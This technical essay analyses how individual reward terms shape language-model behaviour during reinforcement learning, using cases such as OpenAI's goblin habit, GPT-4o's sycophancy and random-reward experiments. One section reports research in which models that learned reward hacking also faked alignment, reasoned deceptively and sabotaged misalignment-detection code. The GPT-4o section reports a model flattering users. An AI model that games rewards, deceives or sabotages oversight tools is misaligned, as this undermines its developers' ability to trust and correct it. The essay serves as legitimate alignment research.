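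The verifier in these runs never rewarded a wrong answer. The proxy feature came from the prompts, where agreeing with the user often led to the correct answer. A more accurate verifier wouldn't have prevented it.

The estimated change in the tendency to follow hints differed from the measured one by less than 0.033 in every condition. The equation is an identity, so this close match shows mainly that the researchers sampled enough answers. The equation also needs the policy after the update, so it accounts for changes that have already happened, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge.

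In another of their experiments, they trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with GRPO and tracked 15 features of its internal activity, chosen by how strongly each correlated with correct answers before training. Features with a positive correlation generally became more active and those with a negative correlation less active, while features with no correlation stayed near their starting levels. The changes levelled off after three to five updates, even though accuracy kept improving. The initial correlation predicted the direction of a feature's change fairly well but was a poor predictor of its size.

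Research on entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible tokens, gives another reason for caution about size. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) describes a similar first-order rule: the change in entropy is minus the step size times the covariance between a token's log probability and its advantage. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a small fraction of tokens dominated that covariance. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the rule with measured changes in entropy and found only weak correlations, perhaps because the theory assumes a simpler optimiser than the one used in practice.

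### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI found a proxy feature in its reward after its models began to mention goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to at least November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

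The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time most of the mentions of "goblin" came from one setting. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so the word was about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it.

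The instructions alone could explain some of that. But OpenAI suspected the training because the word had become more common from one model release to the next. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

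The covariance formula calls for this comparison, which measures whether one reward term scores answers to the same prompt higher when they have the feature. The gap in scores was positive in 76.2% of datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the gap, so we can't work out from this figure how quickly the habit should have spread. The audit also doesn't show whether the scores depended on the creature words or on the playful writing around them. OpenAI says it unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures.

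OpenAI applied the reward only to prompts with the Nerdy instructions, but "goblin" and other creature words also became more common in answers without those instructions. During training, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both sets of answers. For example, if a word's frequency tripled from 1% to 3% with the instructions, it might have gone from 0.01% to 0.03% without them. A covariance computed only on the Nerdy prompts would not show this second increase, because it comes from changes to parameters that all prompts share.

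Later training reinforced the habit. Developers often reuse a model's rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and high-scoring ones are a natural choice. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A model trained on these examples uses the words more readily, so they appear in more of its rollouts.

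OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's news report *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction was never to talk about goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless clearly relevant.

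OpenAI describes the training only as reinforcement learning and names no algorithm, so it may not have used GRPO. The explanation of the cause is still well supported, because the concentration in one personality, the audit scores and the parallel rise during training all point to the same reward.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

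The update combined several changes, whose aims included making better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

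The covariance formula shows how changes that each pass testing alone can fail when combined. Each number here is invented and represents one term's weighted covariance with flattery.

| Reward | Covariance with flattery | Flattery becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | −0.020 | Less common |
| Primary signal and user feedback | −0.020 + 0.015 = −0.005 | Less common |
| Primary signal and another new term | −0.020 + 0.010 = −0.010 | Less common |
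| All three | −0.020 + 0.015 + 0.010 = +0.005 | More common |

A developer who tested each addition separately would see flattery still decline both times. The combined effect requires no unusual interaction between the terms, because their covariances add.

If the algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, an extra term can also weaken the primary signal without favouring flattery. Adding an uncorrelated term with the same spread multiplies the standard deviation by about 1.4, so the primary signal discourages flattery 29% less. It is unknown whether this happened to GPT-4o, because OpenAI doesn't name the algorithm or publish the reward weights.

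OpenAI's explanation is also more tentative than its account of the goblins. OpenAI calls it an "early assessment", says the changes "may have" contributed, and reports no audit of how the individual signals scored sycophantic answers. Memory seemed to make sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Some independent evidence suggests that rewards can push a policy towards agreement. Shapira and colleagues took questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more answers, the selected answer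 agreed with the user more often on those prompts and less often on the rest. The difference in average reward therefore predicted whether agreement would rise or fall, at least when selecting among answers without further training.

They also conjecture that reward data is more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects ratings from the person who wrote the prompt. Each thumbs-up rates a single answer, so doing without preference pairs does not protect against this problem.

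OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the change. Its standard tests looked good, and none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but the measures in such trials include thumbs-up ratings, which the training had just rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later called that the wrong decision, and has since said that behaviour and personality problems can block a launch even when the evidence for them is qualitative.

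### When training rewards cheating

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study on a more serious kind of spread than misplaced goblins, from reward hacking in programming tasks to deception and sabotage elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pre-trained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. Intelligibberish's blog post *Teach a Model to Cheat, Watch It Learn to Deceive* (2026) adds that the researchers chose tasks with vulnerable grading from those used to train Claude models.

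The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary bad actors and pretend to be aligned, though nobody had trained it to do these things. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weaker tool for detecting misalignment. Intelligibberish reports that scores on every misalignment test jumped when the model learned to cheat. The paper also reports that the model reasoned deceptively in 50% of its answers to simple questions about its goals and sabotaged research code in 12% of tests.

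The researchers tried several remedies. Ordinary training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but it stayed misaligned in programming tasks. Prompts that strictly warned against reward hacking during training made the misalignment worse. Prompts that explicitly allowed it, a method called *inoculation prompting*, worked best. Particle.news' digest *Anthropic Study Ties ‘Reward Hacking’ to Broad Misalignment* reports that they reduced misalignment by roughly 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. The proposed explanation is that a model which cheats with permission doesn't learn to associate its behaviour with breaking rules. Anthropic says it already uses such prompts when training Claude, in case it fails to notice some cheating.

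In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main results with GRPO. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems with exploitable tests and hints about how to exploit them, and ran each condition five times. They measured misalignment as the average of ten scores, eight from an automated auditor that held long conversations with the model and two from scenarios in which the model could harm people for its own benefit.

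Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat and didn't rise in runs where they never learned to. Closing the loopholes prevented this rise. Inoculation prompts reduced misalignment to about the level of models that never cheated, even though the inoculated models still cheated.

The pair also tried giving the model permission in advance, by first training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then expressed approval of reward hacking, even when challenged. After reinforcement learning without inoculation prompts, however, it was more misaligned than the models without that preparation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, against 0.25 to 0.36. What a model says about a behaviour before reinforcement learning is evidently a poor guide to how that behaviour will generalise.

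Soubki and colleagues suggest that proxy features correlated with reward could explain this kind of misalignment, but their experiments don't test that. The explanation would be most convincing if the cheating rollouts already contained traces of deceptive reasoning that scored better than average, but the study's results could have arisen without them. As with the goblins, behaviour may have spread through shared parameters to prompts where the training reward was never applied.

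The evidence for inoculation prompts is mixed. Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit. Anthropic has reported that it is hard to predict which prompts will work, and that further training sometimes weakens the effect.

Closing loopholes is the more direct remedy, but it takes a lot of work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that the model's developers audited their training environments before the training run, but still had to make 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during it as the model found new ways to earn reward. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, by Qi, Wright and colleagues, recommends combining attacks on the environments to find weaknesses, monitoring of rollouts and inoculation prompts, because some reward hacking will get through.

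## What a single training run can and cannot show about causes

To call a reward term the cause of a behaviour is to make a claim about a second model, the one that the same recipe would have produced without that term. If $F$ is how often the final model shows the behaviour, then

$$\text{effect of term } k = \mathbb{E}\big[F(\text{full recipe})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[F(\text{recipe without term } k)\big]$$

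where each average is over many seeds. A single run with the term supplies one value towards the first average and none towards the second. Anything else a developer learns from that run is indirect evidence about the model that nobody trained.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

A behaviour seen after training may already have been present in the starting model. R1-Zero became known for stopping mid-solution to question its own reasoning, and many people credited reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote things like "Aha" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero does this more often, so training seems to have amplified an existing habit.

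The prompt format can affect a model's score more than training does. Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without further training, on MATH-500 with three prompt formats. It solved 0% of the problems with the R1 format, 50.6% with Qwen's own format and 69.0% with the question alone. A developer who uses different formats before and after training could mistake a gap this large for learning.

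A habit that a model picks up in training may also come from the other reward terms, the update rule or chance. OpenAI changed several things at once in its sycophantic GPT-4o update. GRPO's division by length can make wrong answers longer whatever the reward. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models with different habits, and a developer with only one run cannot measure that variation.

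### A reward curve for each term

A developer can plot the average score on each reward term at every step to see which terms the policy got better at, and when. In NVIDIA's mathematics runs, these plots showed that the policy learned to be brief within about 100 steps while correctness fell, which the total reward alone would not have shown.

The score for a reward term can rise during training even if that term didn't cause the rise. Suppose a developer logs a friendliness score but gives it a weight of 0 in the reward. If correct answers happen to be friendlier than wrong ones, training on correctness will still raise the friendliness score.

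A flat curve also doesn't show whether a reward term is influencing training. A term that rewards reasoning in one language might stay near 1 throughout a run because it counteracts another term that pushes the model towards mixing languages. The curve could look the same if the term had no influence.

### Comparing scores with and without a feature

In a *score audit*, the developer chooses a feature, such as exclamation marks, labels which rollouts have it, and compares one reward term's average score for answers with and without it. OpenAI's goblin audit was a score audit. The comparison has to be between answers to the same prompt. Otherwise a judge that gives fairy tales high scores would seem to favour goblins, even if it never scored a goblin story above another story for the same prompt.

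An audit shows whether a term pushes the policy towards the feature at that point in training, but not why. In the earlier example, the judge scored only friendliness, yet it gave an average of 0.80 to answers with an exclamation mark and 0.40 to answers without one.

To check whether the exclamation marks themselves affect the scores, the developer can delete them, change nothing else and score the answers again. Fein and colleagues did something similar when they added a hedge to correct answers. In the example, the edited answers would keep their scores, so telling this judge to ignore punctuation would be useless. Training would still spread exclamation marks, because it reinforces whole answers. Comparing the scores of unedited answers is therefore a better way to predict what training will do, while the edit is more useful for choosing a remedy.

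### Feature imprint

With many features, a developer can use regression to separate them. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, call the result a *feature imprint*. They took 160,800 pairs of dialogues from a public preference dataset and fitted

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_j \beta_j f_j(t) + \text{error}$$

Here $r(t)$ is a reward model's score for text $t$, and $f_j(t)$ is 1 if the text has feature $j$ and 0 otherwise. The constant $\alpha_i$ absorbs what the two texts in pair $i$ share, including the prompt, much as GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The imprint $\beta_j$ is the difference in score that goes with feature $j$ when the other listed features stay the same.

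GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were intended, and the other 17, including eloquence and positive sentiment, were not. The researchers dropped any feature that the others predicted with an $R^2$ above 0.8, since regression can't separate such features reliably. Harmlessness had an imprint of 2.09 points and eloquence had one of 0.81, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2.

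The most persuasive part of the study compares the reward model with an earlier one trained only on other datasets, which had an imprint of −0.85 for harmlessness and 1.40 for eloquence. Unlike a coefficient from a single reward model, this comparison gives some evidence of how the preference dataset changed the reward model, because the earlier model is close to what training without that dataset would have produced.

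An imprint also depends on which features are on the list. For the friendliness judge, exclamation marks have an imprint of zero if the list includes friendliness and 0.40 if it doesn't. Both numbers are correct, but a developer would be mistaken to read the zero as "training won't spread exclamation marks".

How strongly training favors a feature at first depends on the feature's frequency as well as its imprint. If the features are unrelated to one another, one with an imprint of 2 that appears in 1% of answers has a covariance with the score of about 0.02, while one with an imprint of 0.2 that appears in half of them has a covariance of 0.05 and so spreads faster at first. Revel and colleagues scored stored dialogues and trained no policy, so their figures describe only the grader.

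### A push at one moment

An audit measures the push on the policy at one checkpoint, while the final frequency of a feature depends on the pushes at every step:

$$F_T - F_0 \approx \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathrm{Cov}_t(f, A)$$

The covariance changes as the policy changes. In the exclamation-mark example, extrapolating linearly from the first step would predict that the frequency rises from 20% to 100% in 200 steps. It actually stops at 31%, because the reward also counts correctness, and 31% of the answers that were both correct and friendly had an exclamation mark to begin with. If the judge slightly favours exclamation marks, the frequency rises towards 100%, but the gap in the first audit is 0.41 instead of 0.40, a difference few audits could detect.

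An audit of rollouts from only one point in training can miss a feature of the answers. Early in training the feature may not have appeared yet, and by the end every answer may have it, leaving none without it for comparison. Auditing several saved checkpoints avoids both problems.

Even a perfect audit of every training step would describe only the run that took place. Suppose two judges reward nearly the same property, and each contributes half of the training signal that favours flattery. Removing one might leave flattery almost as common, because the other would keep reinforcing it until the model's outputs no longer varied in how much they flatter. An audit of the original run would therefore attribute half of the flattery to a judge whose removal changes almost nothing.

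### Better mathematics from random rewards

The clearest warning comes from an experiment with an uninformative reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, with 16 answers per prompt and no KL penalty. Across runs, they changed only what earned a reward of 1. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 problems before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
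|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| The most common answer, using only problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: each answer had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Setting the chance of a reward to 70%, 30% or even 0.1% gave similar results at different speeds. When the chance was zero, every score was equal and the model didn't change.

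The researchers repeated the experiment with nine other models. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when the reward favoured wrong answers. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse when the reward was random or favoured wrong answers, and both OLMo models improved substantially only when it favoured correct answers.

A developer who had trained only the Qwen model, with a plausible reward such as one for clear explanations, would probably have credited that reward with a 21-point gain. The random reward did cause the gain in one sense, since the model didn't improve in the zero-chance run, which lacked it. But because the reward was random, its content couldn't have guided what the model learned. Testing whether a reward's content matters therefore requires a comparison with a random reward, since a comparison with a run that has no such reward only tests whether including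 it matters.

Something other than the reward must have set the direction, and Shao and colleagues looked for it in the model's existing behavior. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code. The model couldn't run this code and often made up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and about 28% without. (The paper also gives 29% and 35% for the second figure, but 28% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

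Shao and colleagues then changed the Python habit directly. Making the untrained Qwen model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4%, while the same opening cut Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they gave the box reward only to answers without Python, it no longer improved the Qwen model. The reward for wrong answers still improved its MATH-500 score under the same restriction, so Python use can't explain all of the improvement. They mention less repetition as another useful habit that training easily brings out.

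### The dispute over clipping

Random rewards have no covariance with code, so the first-order formula predicts no systematic change. Shao and colleagues proposed that GRPO's clipping causes one. Under random rewards, a token is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one of the same size, so the two cancel on average. But once a token's probability has risen past the upper limit, clipping removes the gradient from positive advantages and leaves the gradient from negative ones, so the average update lowers the probability. Below the lower limit, the average update raises it.

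Clipping limits affect common and rare tokens differently. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so it can only be pushed up. A token that starts at 0.02 is pushed down once its probability reaches 0.024. Common habits should therefore grow at the expense of rare ones, whatever the reward.

Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways. One was to switch it off in the code. The other two changed the batch sizes so that each batch of answers produced only one update, which leaves nothing to clip. None of the three gave a reliable gain. But the runs with altered batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, which could explain why their accuracy stayed flat. Results with clipping switched off varied widely with the random seed, and some runs reached high accuracy.

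Oertell, Zhan and colleagues objected that the gain wasn't dependable. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with random rewards, using each of four algorithms. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and with REBEL, a method that fits changes in the policy's log probabilities to differences in reward. It changed a lot with PPO and GRPO, and with GRPO it rose on one seed and fell on another. In their toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start.

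The toy result supports Shao and colleagues' view that the algorithm favours existing behaviours. The disagreement is over whether this reliably improves a language model, and two seeds with opposite results are a good reason to doubt that it does.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the reverse of the original clipping result. They used Shao and colleagues' settings in different training software and ran each condition several times. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. It made the policy's answers less varied, and removing it made them more varied, but accuracy could improve in either case.

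Their own explanation is that stronger models lose less from mislabelled answers. They calculate the expected loss for a group of $G$ answers, $n_c$ of them correct, as

$$\frac{n_c(G - n_c)}{G}$$

This is the entire push towards correct answers that an accurate reward would have given. Random rewards therefore give an average push of zero for both strong and weak models. The amount of push lost is also the same whether 4 or 12 out of 16 answers are correct. The formula may help explain why some runs are steadier than others, but it does not explain why accuracy would rise.

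Chance could have a larger effect than these papers allow. Even when the average push on a habit is zero, the habit can drift in a single run, and if it reaches 100% it stays there because no other answers are left to reinforce. In an idealised random walk, a habit that starts at 65% reaches 100% in 65% of runs and disappears in the rest. Writing code helps this model, so many unclipped runs would improve by chance alone. This is only a rough picture, because real training shares parameters between prompts and habits, but it fits the wide spread between seeds.

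### Memorised problems and weak baselines

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized the MATH-500 benchmark. Given only the first 60% of each problem, the model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newer set of problems, from May 2025, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. Qwen's pre-training data had evidently included MATH-500 problems, so random rewards might only have helped the model recall them.

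Wu and colleagues then trained the same model on randomly generated arithmetic that it couldn't have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable and produced marginal gains at best, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. These results are good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence that memory explains the MATH-500 gain, because being new to the model isn't the only way long sums differ from competition problems.

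Shao and colleagues found that random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME competition. On the 2025 competition, whose questions postdate the models' training data, only the reward for correct answers added more than 4.5 points. However, the Qwen model still did well when the researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems. It couldn't have done this by reciting stored answers, so it may have memorised methods as well.

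*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the model that seem to trigger memorised answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes the memorisation explanation that the paper is meant to test.

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't be the full explanation, because a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs also improved under random rewards. Its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, in an unclipped run that later collapsed. They also acknowledge that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH-500, so this case doesn't settle whether contamination is the full explanation.

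A simpler objection is that papers may understate the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than Qwen's own releases or standardised tests did. Some trained models scored lower than a properly tested untrained one.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | Accuracy |
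|---|---|
| Untrained, usual prompt | 49.4% |
| Untrained, made to begin with Python | 64.4% |
| Untrained, question alone (Liu and colleagues) | 69.0% |
| Trained with random rewards | 70.8% |
| Trained with correct rewards | 78.5% |

Test settings differed somewhat between the two studies, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Deleting the prompt format raises the score almost as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. The blog post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a 19.4% improvement from an irrelevant prompt, with no training. Training with correct rewards still scores more than 9 points above the best untrained result.

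The starting model and the prompt therefore explain most of the gain from random rewards. It is still unclear what moves the policy towards its better habits, and whether it does so reliably. Shao and colleagues left the mechanism to future work in their first version. In their revised abstract of February 2026, they attribute the effect to clipping, which is a firmer claim than the conflicting replications support. They also say in the revision that such gains don't reflect real improvements in capability, and the later evidence supports this well.

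### When one run is enough to act on

A developer doesn't need a causal estimate to fix a reward term that is plainly wrong. An audit or a test with an edited answer is enough evidence. If a verifier rewards answers that list every number from 10 to 20, it needs repair whether or not the policy has learned to write such lists. So does a judge that scores the same answer higher when an exclamation mark is added.

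One run can also justify removing a reward term when several kinds of evidence agree and losing the term would do little harm. OpenAI's removal of the Nerdy reward meets this standard, since a mistake would only have made the model's style less playful. If a run is teaching a model to sabotage code, the developer should stop the run before looking for the cause.

A single run can't show what removing a reward term would do when the term also has useful effects. A judge that encourages flattery may also keep answers polite, and the run doesn't show how much of either would remain without it. It also can't show how much each of several correlated terms contributed to a behavior. An audit that finds no gap for a term doesn't rule that term out as a cause, because habits can spread from other prompts through shared parameters, and the audit may have come too early or too late.

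Crediting a reward with an improvement needs the most caution, since a model can also score higher after training on random rewards. A developer should at least test the original model with its best prompt, use problems newer than its training data, and try a second model family. The ICML version of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends random or wrong rewards as a control. Each of Shao and colleagues' runs took about 24 hours on eight GPUs, so a control run for a model of that size should take about as long.

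## Removing one reward term at a time

A *leave-one-out run* repeats the full training recipe with one reward term removed. Comparing the results with and without the term gives an estimate of its effect, which a single run can't provide. If models trained with a friendliness judge flatter the user in 20% of test conversations, and models trained without it do so in 6%, the judge's estimated effect is a 14 percentage point increase in flattery.

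### The procedure

Suppose a recipe rewards correctness, format, brevity, friendliness and safety, and the developer thinks the friendliness term causes flattery. The test goes like this:

1. Start from the same checkpoint as the full recipe, with the same prompts, number of steps and other settings.
2. Set the weight of friendliness to 0 and leave the other four weights alone.
3. Train both recipes with several seeds each.
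4. Give every finished model the same flattery test, with prompts that training didn't include and a scoring method that isn't part of the reward.
5. Compare the two averages.

Setting the weight to 0 is better than deleting the code, because the run can still log the friendliness score.

Total reward can't be used to compare the two recipes, because if each term is worth up to 1, the full recipe can reach 5 and the one with a term removed can reach only 4. The friendliness judge's score is also a poor test, because only the full recipe trains the model to raise it.

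Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Replan for Error Recovery*, removed one reward signal at a time when training a 2-billion-parameter model that plans a robot arm's actions. Every run started from the same supervised checkpoint. They tested the models on 1,503 situations from tasks not used in training, and measured how often each model finished the task and how often it did so without misplacing an object or picking up the wrong one. Similar checking programs supplied the reward and the test results, so a flaw they shared would go unnoticed. The paper reports one number per variant, with no spread across seeds.

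Removing a reward term can change other parts of the recipe. For example, if the software discards groups whose total scores are all equal, removing the friendliness term makes it discard more groups in which every answer is correct, so the recipes with and without that term learn from different prompts. An experimenter also has to decide whether to keep gates that depend on the removed term. If brevity is rewarded only when the answer is correct, removing the correctness term but keeping the gate still rewards correct answers, provided they are short.

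The budget also needs a definition, because answers may grow longer without a brevity term, and the same number of steps then takes more compute. It is usually simpler to fix the number of steps and report the extra compute alongside the result.

### Removing a term makes the others stronger

Removing a term is more complicated in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, because that standard deviation changes when a term is removed. For example, if a group of four answers has correctness scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and style scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0, with equal weights, removing the style term lowers the standard deviation by about 29%.

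| Answer | Correctness | Style | Advantage with both terms | Advantage with correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −1 |

With both terms, the standard deviation is 0.71. Correctness and style each move an answer 0.5 above or below the average score, so each contributes $0.5/0.71 = 0.71$ to the size of the advantage. Without style, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 and correctness contributes 1, which is 41% more. If the trained model behaves differently, the cause could be the missing style reward or the stronger correctness reward.

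Lowering the weight of correctness to compensate does nothing, because GRPO cancels any factor that multiplies the whole reward. The 41% increase occurs only in groups where style used to vary, so those prompts gain influence relative to the others. If it occurred in every group, an optimiser such as AdamW would mostly cancel it. Any KL penalty also becomes weaker relative to the advantages.

When two terms conflict, removing one can instead weaken the other. If the style scores in the same group are 0, 0, 1 and 0, the totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and correctness contributes 1.15. Removing style reduces that contribution to 1.

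How much the rescaling matters depends on how much the removed term varied. In the earlier example with exclamation marks, removing the friendliness judge lowers the standard deviation from 0.56 to 0.5. At the first step, the rescaling accounts for only about 3% of the difference between the two recipes' effects on exclamation marks.

There are several ways to reduce the problem. The table applies each to the group above.

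| Version | Average advantage of a correct answer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.71 | |
| Delete style | 1.00 | Correctness gets stronger |
| Delete style but keep the old divisor | 0.71 | Style still affects the size of updates |
| Drop the division from both recipes | 0.50, with or without style | Both recipes differ from the original |
| Shuffle the style scores within the group | 0.64 | Adds noise |

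To keep the old divisor, the software still scores style and computes the standard deviation of the full reward, but leaves style out of the scores it divides. The developer still pays to run the style judge. Style also keeps some influence on training, because prompts whose answers vary a lot in style still get smaller updates. The match with the full recipe's divisor weakens as training goes on, because the new policy's answers may vary more or less in style than the full recipe's would have.

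Dropping the division by the group's standard deviation makes the comparison clean, but it measures the term's effect in a different recipe. The difference can be large. In the tool-calling experiment by Liu, Dong and colleagues, GRPO without the division never learned the required format. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that some loss should be expected, because the division acts as a separate step size for each prompt, with larger steps where the objective is smoother. Other results suggest that the loss can be small. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and got similar performance whether they divided by the group's standard deviation, by the batch's or not at all. *Part I* (2025) found that training was steadier without the division when the scores in a group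 were nearly equal, as on easy problems. Dropping the division is riskier with a composite reward, because the division affects the balance between terms as well as between prompts.

Shuffling reassigns the style scores at random within the group, so they keep the same spread but no longer favour stylish answers. In the example, both style points land on correct answers in one case out of six, which doubles the gap between correct and wrong answers. In another case out of six, both land on wrong answers, so every total is 1 and the group provides no training signal. The average comes close to the full recipe's but doesn't match it, and individual answers get rewards they didn't earn. Since random rewards alone can change a model's behaviour, a shuffled run isn't a neutral baseline. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in research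 on predicting people's choices, treating swapping in another participant's rewards as a different operation from deleting them.

Normalising each term separately doesn't avoid the problem if a batch step follows, as it does in Liu, Dong and colleagues' method. If every group in the batch looked like this one, correctness would again contribute 0.71 with the style term and 1 without it. But that change would be the same for the whole batch, so AdamW would mostly cancel it.

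A developer who only wants to know whether to drop a term should delete it without correcting for the rescaling, because the recipe they go on to use will rescale the other terms in the same way. The remedies matter for claims about what the term itself taught the model. For those claims, keeping the old divisor matches the full recipe most closely, and it is worth an extra run when plain deletion shows a large change.

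### Terms that work together and terms that duplicate each other

Leave-one-out runs can also mislead when the effect of one term depends on another. The percentages below are invented. They show how often a model flatters users when two terms, A and B, are present or absent and the rest of the recipe stays the same.

| Terms in the reward | Flattery if A and B need each other | Flattery if A and B are duplicates |
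|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| A | 5% | 20% |
| B | 6% | 20% |
| A and B | 20% | 20% |

In the first case, removing A lowers flattery from 20% to 6%, and removing B lowers it from 20% to 5%. Leave-one-out assigns 14 percentage points to A and 15 to B, a total of 29, although the two terms together raised flattery by only 15. Most of the rise occurs only when both terms are present, so leave-one-out counts it twice. This could happen if another term discourages flattery and neither A nor B is strong enough to outweigh it alone.

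In the second case, either term alone is enough to train the model to flatter, so leave-one-out assigns zero effect to both. A developer who trusted those results would keep both terms, and the model would still learn to flatter.

The *interaction* between two terms measures how far their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, computes it as a difference of differences. For flattery, with $v$ as the percentage for each combination, it is

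$$v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\text{neither})$$

This gives $20 - 5 - 6 + 5 = 14$ points in the first case and $20 - 20 - 20 + 5 = -15$ points in the second. The interaction depends on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. If flattery were 5% with neither term, 10% with either alone and 20% with both, the interaction would be 5 points measured in differences but absent in ratios, since each term doubles the rate.

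*Shapley values* divide the total rise among the reward terms so that the shares add up to the total. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group of cooperating players. The method adds the terms in every possible order and averages the change from adding each one.

| Order | A's contribution | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 5 − 5 = 0 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| B, then A | 20 − 6 = 14 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
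| Average | 7 | 8 |

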